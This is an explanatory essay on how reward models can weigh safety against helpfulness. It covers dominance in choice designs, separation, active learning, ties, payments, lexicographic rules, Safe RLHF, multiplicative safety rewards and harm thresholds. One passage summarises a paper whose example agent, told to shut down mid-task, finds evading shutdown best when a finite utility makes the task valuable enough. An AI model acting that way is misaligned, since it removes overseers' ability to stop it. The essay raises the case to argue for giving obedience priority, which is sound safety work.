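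Designers also remove dominated alternatives, options that are no better than another option on any attribute and worse on at least one. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, find that 78% of all possible choices between two options with two attributes at three levels each contain a dominated or identical option. With four attributes, the share falls to 38%.

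To see how these choices affect the estimates, Bliemer and colleagues simulated 2,500 travellers making eight route choices each. The true cost weight was −1.2, and the travellers valued an hour at $10. The travellers followed a logit model when the routes involved a trade-off but always avoided a dominated route.

| Design | Choices with a dominated route | Cost weight | Value of an hour | Value after rescaling |
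|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72% | −2.24 | $10.60 | $10.63 |
| Efficient | 25% | −1.46 | $10.15 | $9.94 |
| Efficient, dominated routes removed | 0% | −1.19 | $9.98 | $10.01 |
| Near-orthogonal | 63% | none | none | none |
| Near-orthogonal | 100% | none | none | none |

An ordinary logit model has the same noise level for every choice. When people avoid dominated routes more reliably than the model predicts, the fitted weights all become larger. The ratio of the weights is distorted less, though the errors in the first two rows were statistically significant.

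To correct the bias, Bliemer and colleagues propose multiplying the scores in each choice by $M^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a fitted parameter. To calculate $M$, they add up how much each option loses on every attribute where its rival is better, then divide the smallest of these totals by their average. $M$ is 0 when one option is best on everything and 1 when the options lose equally. In practice they use a smooth approximation that avoids dividing by zero. In the design with 25% dominated choices, the multiplier was 4.9 for those choices and between 1.01 and 1.12 for the others, and the value of an hour was no longer significantly different from $10. In the design with 72% dominated choices, the correction did not remove the bias.

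The information matrix can't reveal this problem, because it is calculated on the assumption that the logit model is right. The design with 25% dominated choices scored better on the usual measure of efficiency than the design in the third row.

The 63% design contained three trade-offs but still gave no estimates, because all three exchanged time for money at the same rate, $1 for five minutes. Weights in that ratio score the two routes in each trade-off equally and correctly predict every other choice, so the data are separated. Deleting the dominated routes would not help, since the remaining choices would all depend on the same combination of the weights.

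The same could happen in the extended example. Strictly speaking, the less helpful of two equally safe responses is a dominated alternative, so removing all pairs with a dominated alternative would delete 60 of the 100, including every pair tied on safety. The remaining pairs would be 20 unanimous choices at a one-point lead and 20 split choices at a four-point lead. Both weights would then diverge while their ratio tended to 4. Developers should keep the tied pairs, where the less helpful response won a quarter of the time, and vary the leads.

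A few dominated alternatives are also worth keeping to check raters' attention. In a survey by Bliemer and colleagues, 360 people made 16 route choices each and picked a dominated route 75 times, in about 3% of the choices that contained one. For a reward model, the equivalent is a pair in which the unsafe response is also clearly less helpful. The share of raters who choose the unsafe response estimates how often raters choose by mistake. Without that estimate, mistakes can look like a willingness to trade safety for helpfulness.

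### Letting the model choose the next pair

A developer with thousands of unlabelled pairs can't inspect them all for good trade-offs, but active learning can automate the search. The developer fits a reward model, scores the unlabelled pairs by how informative their labels are likely to be, sends the highest-scoring pairs to raters and refits the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one common rule, which selects the pairs where the model is least confident, and contrasts it with rules based on Fisher information.

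Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the classical designs, which they applied to the features that feed the final linear layer, performed best and most consistently. Letting raters compare responses to different prompts made labelling significantly more efficient. Such comparisons also link prompts to each other, which ordinary preference data do not do.

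*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise trains only a linear layer on a frozen language model, so that changes in the features don't affect the comparison of selection rules. Developers who train the whole network can't rely on those results directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that optimal designs often depend on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

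Separation makes this dependence worse. Computing $p(1-p)$ for an unlabelled pair requires a predicted $p$, which depends on a safety weight that the data don't determine. Suppose training happened to stop at a safety weight of 15 and a helpfulness weight of 1.10. The model then predicts that, 99.998% of the time, raters will prefer a safe response to an unsafe one that is four points more helpful. If raters would in fact split 60 to 40, the predicted $p(1-p)$ is about one ten-thousandth of the true value, so the rule skips the pairs that would correct the model.

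Starting with too small a safety weight does less damage. With a squared penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the earlier fit had an exchange rate of 3.3, so the rule would favour leads of about three points. If raters unanimously chose the safe response at those leads, the next fit would have a higher rate and the rule would move to larger leads. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) combines such a penalty with selection by Fisher information. Another precaution is to choose some pairs by feature differences alone. One rule that Shen and colleagues tested does this by maximising the determinant of $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, which contains no predicted probabilities.

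A selection rule can only choose from pairs already in the pool, so the developer may have to create unsafe responses with large enough leads.

### Asking how strong the preference is

Answers about strength can put an upper limit on the exchange rate even if no rater ever chooses an unsafe response. Suppose a rater picks the safe response over an unsafe one that is four points more helpful, but calls this a weaker preference than the one between two equally safe responses two points apart. Then

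$$0 < s-4h < 2h,$$

so the exchange rate is between 4 and 6. The rater has to judge strength on the same scale in both comparisons, but nobody has to accept an unsafe response.

*ResponseRank* turns such judgments into a training method. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, usually within one rater's answers. If $g_j$ is the score gap in favour of the chosen response in the $j$th comparison, the probability of the ordering is

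$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{g_j}}{1+\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{g_l}}.$$

With a single comparison, this is the Bradley-Terry probability. With several, the model must also assign larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. The method assumes only that the signal rises or falls consistently with preference strength within each group, so it can use data from both slow and fast raters. The overall scale of the weights can still diverge if one weighting reproduces every ordering, but the orderings limit the ratios between weights.

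In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched the standard model with 61% to 83% of the data. Its experiments on human preferences used MultiPref, a collection in which 227 raters compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations for each pair. The results depended on the signal:

- Agreement among the four annotations raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the standard model with about 30% fewer pairs.
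- Raters' own reports of a slight or clear preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response times did not help, possibly because raters also had to write justifications and answer other questions.

Agreement among raters is a poor guide to how strongly they put safety first. If all four raters choose the safe response in every pair, agreement is at its maximum for all of them and can't be used to rank the pairs by strength of preference. Agreement also measures how many raters share a preference, which may differ from how strongly any of them holds it.

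Response times looked more promising in a controlled task that *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalysed. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. On average they took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried more information about the size, though still only 0.035 bits.

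Using response times assumes that quick answers reflect strong preferences. In safety comparisons, a rater may instead answer quickly because they reject a response after seeing one alarming word, without considering how helpful it is. This shortcut would look like a very large safety weight.

### Ties and money

A developer can also let raters declare a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper. If $g$ is the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$, then

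$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-g}}, \qquad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{g}},$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter $\theta \ge 1$ controls how readily raters declare one. Ties become very unlikely at large score gaps in either direction. A single tie between a safe response and a more helpful unsafe one therefore stops the safety weight from diverging on its own, even if the safe response wins every other comparison.

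Forcing a choice discards this information. Liu and colleagues assume that raters who see a tie choose at random, and show that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model underestimates score gaps as a result. The error can't exceed $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, so it is proportionally larger for small gaps. With $\theta = 3$, raters call equally good responses a tie half the time. A true gap of 1 then appears as 0.77, and a true gap of 6 appears as 5.49. If the first gap comes from one point of helpfulness and the second from safety, the apparent exchange rate is 7.2 instead of 6.

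The assumption that undecided raters choose at random may be wrong in safety comparisons. If they choose the safe response out of caution, forced choices record their indifference as unanimous support for safety. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with ties worked better, but language models supplied the tie labels, so the result shows little about how people use a tie option.

Money gives answers an explicit scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Their reward model minimises

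$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the amount the rater would pay to move from $y_i$ to $y_i'$. If raters would pay $5 for safety and $1 for a point of helpfulness, the exchange rate is 5. The two amounts can come from separate pairs, so the developer needs no unsafe response that is good enough to tempt anyone.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always select the best language model. Suppose one model does better on a medical prompt and another on a question of wording. Two people can agree on the winner for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices are identical, so any algorithm picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them. The proof concerns error-free choices. They argue that choice frequencies wouldn't reliably measure importance either, because nearly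 everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat correcting either one as an equally large improvement.

Training on payments had a modest advantage over DPO in the paper's experiments. In a small test where two models differed on three prompts, raters could say directly which model they preferred. Training on payments put more weight on the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for payments and 51.1% for DPO). Weighting the comparisons by willingness to pay widened the gap, to 56.7% for payments and 52.8% for DPO. DPO did better on style.

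A test on held-out payments is less convincing. The model trained on payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than the one trained on choices, but only the first model had learned the scale of those payments. The raters also paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money and adjust for differences in how widely each rater's answers vary. A rater who offers the entire budget whenever safety is at stake still reveals only a lower limit on how much they value it, as does a rater who always chooses the safer response. Answering took an estimated 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

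### When the new answers are ambiguous

A balanced pair is informative only if raters notice what distinguishes the responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* replaces the usual log-odds with

$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the score difference after full consideration, $\beta$ measures attention and $\eta$ is a default, such as a preference for the first or the more familiar response. If both can vary between pairs, choices reveal nothing about the scores. Whatever scores an analyst proposes, setting $\eta$ equal to the observed log-odds minus $\beta\Delta$ reproduces all the choice probabilities. A larger neural network or more answers of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity.

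Attention also affects how much a comparison reveals. With known $\beta$ and $\eta$, one answer gives $\beta^2p(1-p)$ of information about $\Delta$, so halving attention cuts the information to a quarter if the probability stays the same. An even split can mean that raters find two responses equally good, or that they answered without noticing the difference. The choices alone don't distinguish these cases, so active learning may keep selecting pairs that confuse raters.

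The 8 unsafe choices in the extended example put an upper limit on the safety weight, assuming raters saw the danger and accepted it in return for four points of helpfulness. If the dangers were harder to spot in the more helpful responses, raters who would never make that trade could have produced the same split by missing the danger about 40% of the time. A developer could test this by pointing out the danger to a random half of the raters. If far fewer of them than of the other raters chose the unsafe response, the original exchange rate partly reflected dangers that raters had missed.

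Repeated comparisons among the same items can expose some of these distortions, because if each item has a single score, the log-odds around any cycle must sum to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. The inconsistencies were small but larger than chance would explain ($p = 0.008$), although pooling different prompts and voters could also cause them. Most preference datasets contain too few repeated comparisons for this test.

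Instructions affect the answers too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed that training people to judge by a particular rule changed the preferences they expressed in a driving task, and that rewording the question sometimes did too. They meant to change how people report their preferences without changing the underlying preferences. In a follow-up, people trained in one task did not apply the rule in a new one, possibly because of fatigue. Raters told to weigh safety against helpfulness might similarly produce a finite exchange rate they would not have used without the instruction.

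Some raters will refuse every trade. If the safe response had won all 20 of the new pairs, Geyer's lower bound on the safety weight would have risen from 3.0 to 6.3, but there would still be no upper bound.

The developer could respond by making the unsafe response much more helpful than the safe one, but it may then be an accurate and detailed answer to a dangerous request. The developer has to produce it, store it securely and ask people to read it, and some of that material could distress them or help someone cause harm. Using milder harms and graded levels reduces the exposure, as does describing a response instead of showing it, for example as "correct, but omits a warning about dosage". Raters then judge a description, as respondents do in a choice experiment, and the developer has to assume that they would make the same choice after reading the response itself.

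## Should a feature that always wins be a weight or a rule?

If raters never trade safety for helpfulness, a developer could write a rule instead of estimating an exchange rate between the two. The rule would rank the safer response higher and consider helpfulness only when two responses are equally safe.

The main argument for a rule is that no finite weight describes people who would never trade safety for helpfulness. A large weight can reproduce their choices only while differences in helpfulness stay within a limited range. The earlier weights of 14.5 for safety and 1.10 for helpfulness were enough for a ten-point scale, but they rank an unsafe response first if its helpfulness score is more than 13.2 points higher. A reward model that estimates helpfulness from text has no ten-point ceiling, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that score higher than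 any the raters saw. A weight that was large enough when developers fitted it may therefore be too small later.

This argument assumes that people hold to one attribute whatever the offer. Few of the Norwegian travellers did, though people may well treat decisions about helping with a nerve agent differently from decisions about a bus fare.

### The axiom that a rule breaks

Reinforcement learning maximises the average of a single number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an average of this kind can represent preferences over uncertain outcomes if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, take as their starting point. Completeness means that a person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity that the comparisons never form a cycle. Independence means that mixing both gambles with the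 same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$:

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

Let $p$ be a safe response that scores 8 for helpfulness, $q$ a safe response that scores 3, and $r$ an unsafe response that also scores 3. A gamble gives either $p$ or $r$. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of $\rho$, the gamble is as good as $q$ when the chance of getting $r$ is $5/(\rho+5)$, which is 10% for $\rho = 45$ and 1% for $\rho = 495$. The exchange rate $\rho$ therefore also determines how much risk of harm someone would accept for a more helpful answer. Someone who follows the rule is never indifferent between the gamble and $q$, because they prefer the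 gamble if there is no chance of getting $r$ and prefer $q$ if there is any chance at all.

Hausner showed in 1954 what remains without continuity. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. Hausner's theorem does not say how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom that fixes the length at two. They call it Safety First, and it states that for any safe gambles $p$ and $q$, an unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

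$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q.$$

However small the chance of the unsafe outcome, it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If preferences among safe gambles are continuous, the utility is then

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\, u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe},\\ (-1,\, 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe},\end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility. The average of the first number is minus the probability of harm, and the second matters only between gambles with equal probabilities. All unsafe outcomes are equally bad here. A developer who wants to rank insults above instructions for a weapon must either call insults safe or add a third number.

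Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to agents that act over many steps. Under an assumption similar to discounting, such an agent has a policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise. By contrast, an agent that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another may need to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. The researchers don't propose a training algorithm, and they concede that goals which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

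Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a similar argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their example, a user tells an AI agent to shut down in the middle of a task. If obeying and finishing the task both add finite amounts to one utility, evading shutdown becomes the best action when the task is valuable enough. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, which makes the utilities non-Archimedean, so no number of gains on the task can outweigh one act of obedience. They also note that such priorities are hard to learn from preference data.

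In their analysis of forced choices, some people may find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and the two are not equally good. If an interviewer makes them choose, they may choose differently on different days, and an observer will think they are making mistakes. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices would return a finite exchange rate even though the rater has none.

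### Choice models with rules in them

Elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, describes choice as a series of eliminations. In the version that *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) sets out, each option has a set of aspects, and each aspect has a positive utility. The person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its utility, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. With two options $x$ and $y$, shared aspects eliminate nothing, so

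$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{U(x\setminus y)}{U(x \setminus y) + U(y\setminus x)},$$

where $U(x\setminus y)$ is the total utility of the aspects that $x$ has and $y$ lacks.

To apply this to the eighty pairs, give every response one aspect of its own with utility 1, an assumption of unique features that *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) also makes when fitting the model to counts of pairwise choices. Give safe responses an aspect with utility $a$, and the more helpful response in each pair an aspect with utility $b$. The log-likelihood is

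$$20\log\frac{a+1}{a+b+2} + 20\log\frac{a+b+1}{a+b+2} + 30\log\frac{b+1}{b+2} + 10\log\frac{1}{b+2}.$$

The first two terms rise towards zero as $a$ grows, and the rest peak at $b = 2$. Their sum has the same upper bound as in the logit model, −22.49, and no finite $a$ reaches it. Elimination by aspects therefore does not solve the problem, although it sounds like a rule. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) points out that it is a random utility model that generalises the standard one. Safety is certain to eliminate its rivals only when its utility is infinite.

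Screening models put the certainty in by hand. In one example from *A Random Attention Model* (2017), an aspect draws attention with some probability, and the person then ignores every option without it. Suppose safety draws attention with probability $\omega$, and the rater otherwise makes ordinary trade-offs. A safe response then beats an unsafe one that is $k$ points more helpful with probability

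$$\omega + (1-\omega)\,\sigma(s - hk).$$

If the safe response always wins, $\omega = 1$ fits the data perfectly and $s$ drops out, so no parameter has to diverge. But the fit doesn't explain why nobody chose the unsafe response. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) makes the general point that if nobody chose an option, the likelihood assigns it zero probability of consideration, whatever the reason.

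The formula is also identical to the one for a pool of strict and flexible raters, with $\omega$ as the share of strict ones. Telling the two apart requires several choices from each rater, which is what a latent-class model uses. It assumes that a share $\pi$ of raters follow the rule, apart from slips at a rate $\varepsilon$, and that the rest make trade-offs. If both groups compare equally safe responses in the same way, the remaining pairs contribute

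$$L_j = \pi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n_j - m_j}\varepsilon^{m_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{i}\sigma(w^\top z_{ij})$$

for rater $j$, who saw $n_j$ pairs that differed in safety and chose the unsafe response in $m_j$ of them.

In the earlier population, 60% of raters always choose the safe response and 40% have an exchange rate of 2. If each rater judges two pairs with a one-point lead and two with a three-point lead, a flexible rater picks the safe response all four times with probability $(0.731\times 0.269)^2 \approx 0.04$. About 62% of raters therefore give one-sided answers, and 97% of those are strict. With enough raters and no slips, the model recovers both the 60% share and the exchange rate of 2, whereas a single logit model gave rates of 4.4 or 52 depending on the pairs. The model also allows for the few flexible raters who give one-sided answers, which deleting all one-sided raters would not do.

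It works because some raters chose unsafe responses. No rater did so in the eighty pairs, and the model reaches its maximum log-likelihood of −22.49 when every rater follows the rule. If every rater instead trades safety off against other features, with a safety weight of 15, the log-likelihood is only 0.00002 lower, so the choices provide practically no evidence for one description over the other.

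Slips make the classes harder to separate. A given sequence of 19 safe choices and one unsafe choice has probability 0.014 for a strict rater who slips 2% of the time and 0.019 for a flexible rater who picks the safe response 95% of the time. Pairs in which the unsafe response has a larger lead in helpfulness would distinguish the two, because only the flexible rater would choose it more often.

### A limit on average harm

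Developers have built several objectives that are meant to protect safety better than a fixed weight does. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains two models on separate comparisons, a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. The policy $\pi$ then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

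In practice, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training maximises the average of $r - \lambda(c-d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also process images, gives the update

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the current average cost relative to the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while there is too much harm and falls when there is less than the limit allows. It is an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, but it follows from the limit and not from anything the raters said.

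This solves the problem of range. Suppose a safe response has cost 0, an unsafe one has cost 1 and is $k$ points more helpful, the reference model produces them equally often, and $\beta = 1$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the log-odds of the unsafe response are $k - \lambda$. Keeping unsafe responses to 1% of replies requires $\lambda = k + \log 99$, which is 8.6 for a four-point lead and 14.6 for a ten-point lead. With the penalty fixed at 8.6, a ten-point lead would produce unsafe replies 80% of the time.

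The limit itself needs a zero point, but comparisons leave an additive constant free. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that this constant can change whether a policy meets the limit. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy avoids this, because the constant cancels, but it is a different requirement. Safe RLHF instead collects a safe or unsafe label for each response. In the form given by *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the loss on a pair is

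$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y^{u}) - c(y^{v})\big) - \log\sigma\big(t_u\,c(y^{u})\big) - \log\sigma\big(t_v\,c(y^{v})\big),$$

where $y^u$ is the more harmful response and $t$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

Unlike a rule, a limit on the average cost can still allow many unsafe responses. If unsafe responses have a cost of 2 and safe ones a cost of −8, a policy can produce unsafe responses 80% of the time and keep the average at zero. If the costs are 8 and −2, it can produce them only 20% of the time, even though both cost models assign the right sign to every response. When a network can fit all the labels, separation returns, and the sizes of the costs depend on when training stops. A developer can reduce the problem by lowering $d$, or by using a cost of 0 or 1 so that the average is the share of unsafe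 responses.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* likewise cautions that its guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each prompt or response. Its experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF reversed the usual roles and maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. That minimum was 70% of the way from the reference policy's average score to the best achievable one. The trained policy chose between the two recorded responses to each prompt. On the training prompts, it raised average safety from −1.90 to −1.60 and average helpfulness from −0.89 to −0.648, almost exactly the required −0.647. It also met the requirement on about 7,000 test prompts. The scores come from fitted models, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can meet a limit, not that people would find the responses safer.

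*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

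### A reward that falls to zero

OpenAI used a different formula when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two grades between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety grade $s$ measures how well the response complies with a written policy. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A response can get a high helpfulness grade $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and explaining a refusal well.

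A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is, but a borderline one can still win. A response with a safety grade of $s = 0.5$ and helpfulness of $h = 0.9$ earns $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, while a fully compliant one with $h = 0.4$ earns 0.40. Because $h$ cannot exceed 1, no response with $s$ below 0.4 could beat the compliant one, so a more capable language model can't make up for a safety grade that low by giving more helpful answers.

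The formula works as a rule for comparing single responses, but not for comparing policies that risk a violation. A severe violation earns zero, the same as a harmless response with no value to the user, and training maximises the average. A policy that earns 0.9 on nine replies in ten and commits a severe violation on the tenth averages 0.81, which is higher than the 0.8 earned by a policy that always complies. Under the Safety First axiom, the compliant policy would be better.

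Yuan and colleagues compared this training with OpenAI's earlier method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. In a controlled experiment, they tested two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, although those two models differ in many other ways. Automated graders judged four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled experiment, the new training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and left safety about the same on other prompts. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

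Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining violations also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

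These results favour the new training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two grades. The models also learned from new examples that included partial answers, and the helpfulness grade rewarded constructive refusals. A weighted sum of the same grades might have done as well. OpenAI also ran the evaluation itself.

### Two preferences combined after training

Developers can also postpone the trade-off until after training. The preference vectors that Liang and colleagues extract from models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness separately give a combined model with parameters

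$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}},$$

where $\phi_{\text{harm}}$ is the harmlessness vector. Changing a coefficient $\eta$ takes seconds and no retraining. They set both to 1, because scores on a validation set peaked near there, and leave a principled way of choosing them as an open problem.

The next table gives GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings out of 10 on Llama 3.1 8B, and how often each method's replies beat the others' in a small test with human judges.

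| Method | Helpfulness rating | Human win rate, helpfulness | Human win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.8 | 38% | 59% |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.9 | 32% | 55% |
| BFPO | 5.4 | 52% | 34% |
| Preference Vector | 6.1 | 78% | 52% |

Preference vectors were clearly the most helpful and nearly as harmless as the best alternatives. Their coefficients multiply changes in a network's parameters, not rewards, so they don't give an exchange rate between preferences. One preference can also interfere with another. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and psychological support to Llama 3.2 3B, the harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67, although the harmlessness coefficient had not changed.

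None of these methods gets its trade-off from the comparisons alone.

| Form | Can more helpfulness make up for harm? | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Yes | The weight |
| Limit on average harm | Yes, up to the limit | The limit, and a zero and a scale for harm |
| Helpfulness times safety | Only if the violation is not severe | Grades with a meaningful zero |
| Combined preference vectors | Yes | Two coefficients |
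| Strict rule | No | A definition of "equally safe" |

### Tiny gains in safety

Under a strict rule that puts safety first, a negligible gain in safety outweighs any loss of helpfulness. If a model estimates a 1.000% chance of harm for one answer and 1.001% for another, the first wins even if it is useless. Exact ties are rare on a continuous scale, so helpfulness would hardly ever affect the choice. The rule would usually favor a bare refusal, because almost every informative answer carries some risk and a refusal usually carries less.

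The usual reply is to ignore small differences. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) simulates five ways of choosing, including one such rule, Tversky's lexicographic semiorder. Under this rule, the most important feature decides only if the options differ on it by more than a just noticeable difference, which the paper sets to 0.2 for features between 0 and 1. For all five ways of choosing, flexible models generally predicted the simulated choices better than a logistic regression did.

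Ignoring small safety differences can produce cycles. Suppose responses A, B and C have safety scores of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 and helpfulness scores of 3, 5 and 7. B beats A and C beats B on helpfulness, because the safety gaps of 0.15 are too small to count. But A beats C on safety, because their gap of 0.30 is large enough to count. No reward model that gives each response one score can reproduce this cycle. Sorting responses into a few safety grades avoids cycles, but then a tiny safety difference decides the comparison whenever it crosses a grade boundary.

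We can estimate the just noticeable difference in safety from choices if helpfulness decides some pairs with small safety gaps. If the safer response won every comparison, we can conclude only that the just noticeable difference is smaller than the smallest safety gap in the data.

### Where the threshold comes from

A developer might apply the rule only to responses whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This is more practical, but it brings the exchange rate back. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. Let $q$ be the probability that a response is harmful, $c_{\text{FP}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless response and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. The developer should block the response if

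$$q \ge \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}.$$

A threshold of 1% is right if letting a harmful response through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and a threshold of 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. If harm is infinitely worse, the threshold is zero and the developer must block everything. Anyone who chooses a threshold above zero is treating harm as only finitely worse, and one-sided comparisons can't determine how much worse.

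The argument for a threshold is that developers can discuss it openly and change it without retraining. Gans adds a statistical argument for keeping preferences out of training. When developers weight some errors more heavily and also penalise complexity, the model's predictions can shrink towards the middle until it no longer distinguishes cases that matter, and no later choice of threshold can recover the distinction. He proves that training without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision, under conditions that some common weightings violate. The conclusion can also reverse if people find the probabilities too hard to use well. His argument supports using a separate harm model rather than a safety weight inside a single reward, but that model must produce accurate probabilities of harm, which requires labelled responses, not just comparisons.

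### When the safety label is wrong

False alarms from the safety classifier do more damage as the safety weight grows. Under a rule, an excellent answer wrongly marked unsafe loses to every response that the classifier marks as safe.

Unsafe responses that the classifier misses are worse, because selecting for helpfulness favors them. Suppose unsafe responses are more helpful than safe ones, 20% of a language model's candidate responses are unsafe, and the classifier misses 5% of those. Then 1% of all candidates are unsafe but marked safe. If the developer generates 16 candidates per prompt and keeps the most helpful one marked safe, the result is unsafe for $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$ of prompts. With 100 candidates, it is unsafe for 63%. This happens even though the rule works as intended, and reinforcement learning has the same effect with many more candidates.

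A large finite weight on the same yes-or-no label has this weakness too. Graded safety scores help if the classifier is less confident about the responses it gets wrong. A better classifier also helps, since missing 0.5% of unsafe responses instead of 5% lowers the 15% figure to 1.6%. But a developer can't measure the miss rate from pairwise comparisons, because a rater who calls one response safer than another has not said whether either is safe.
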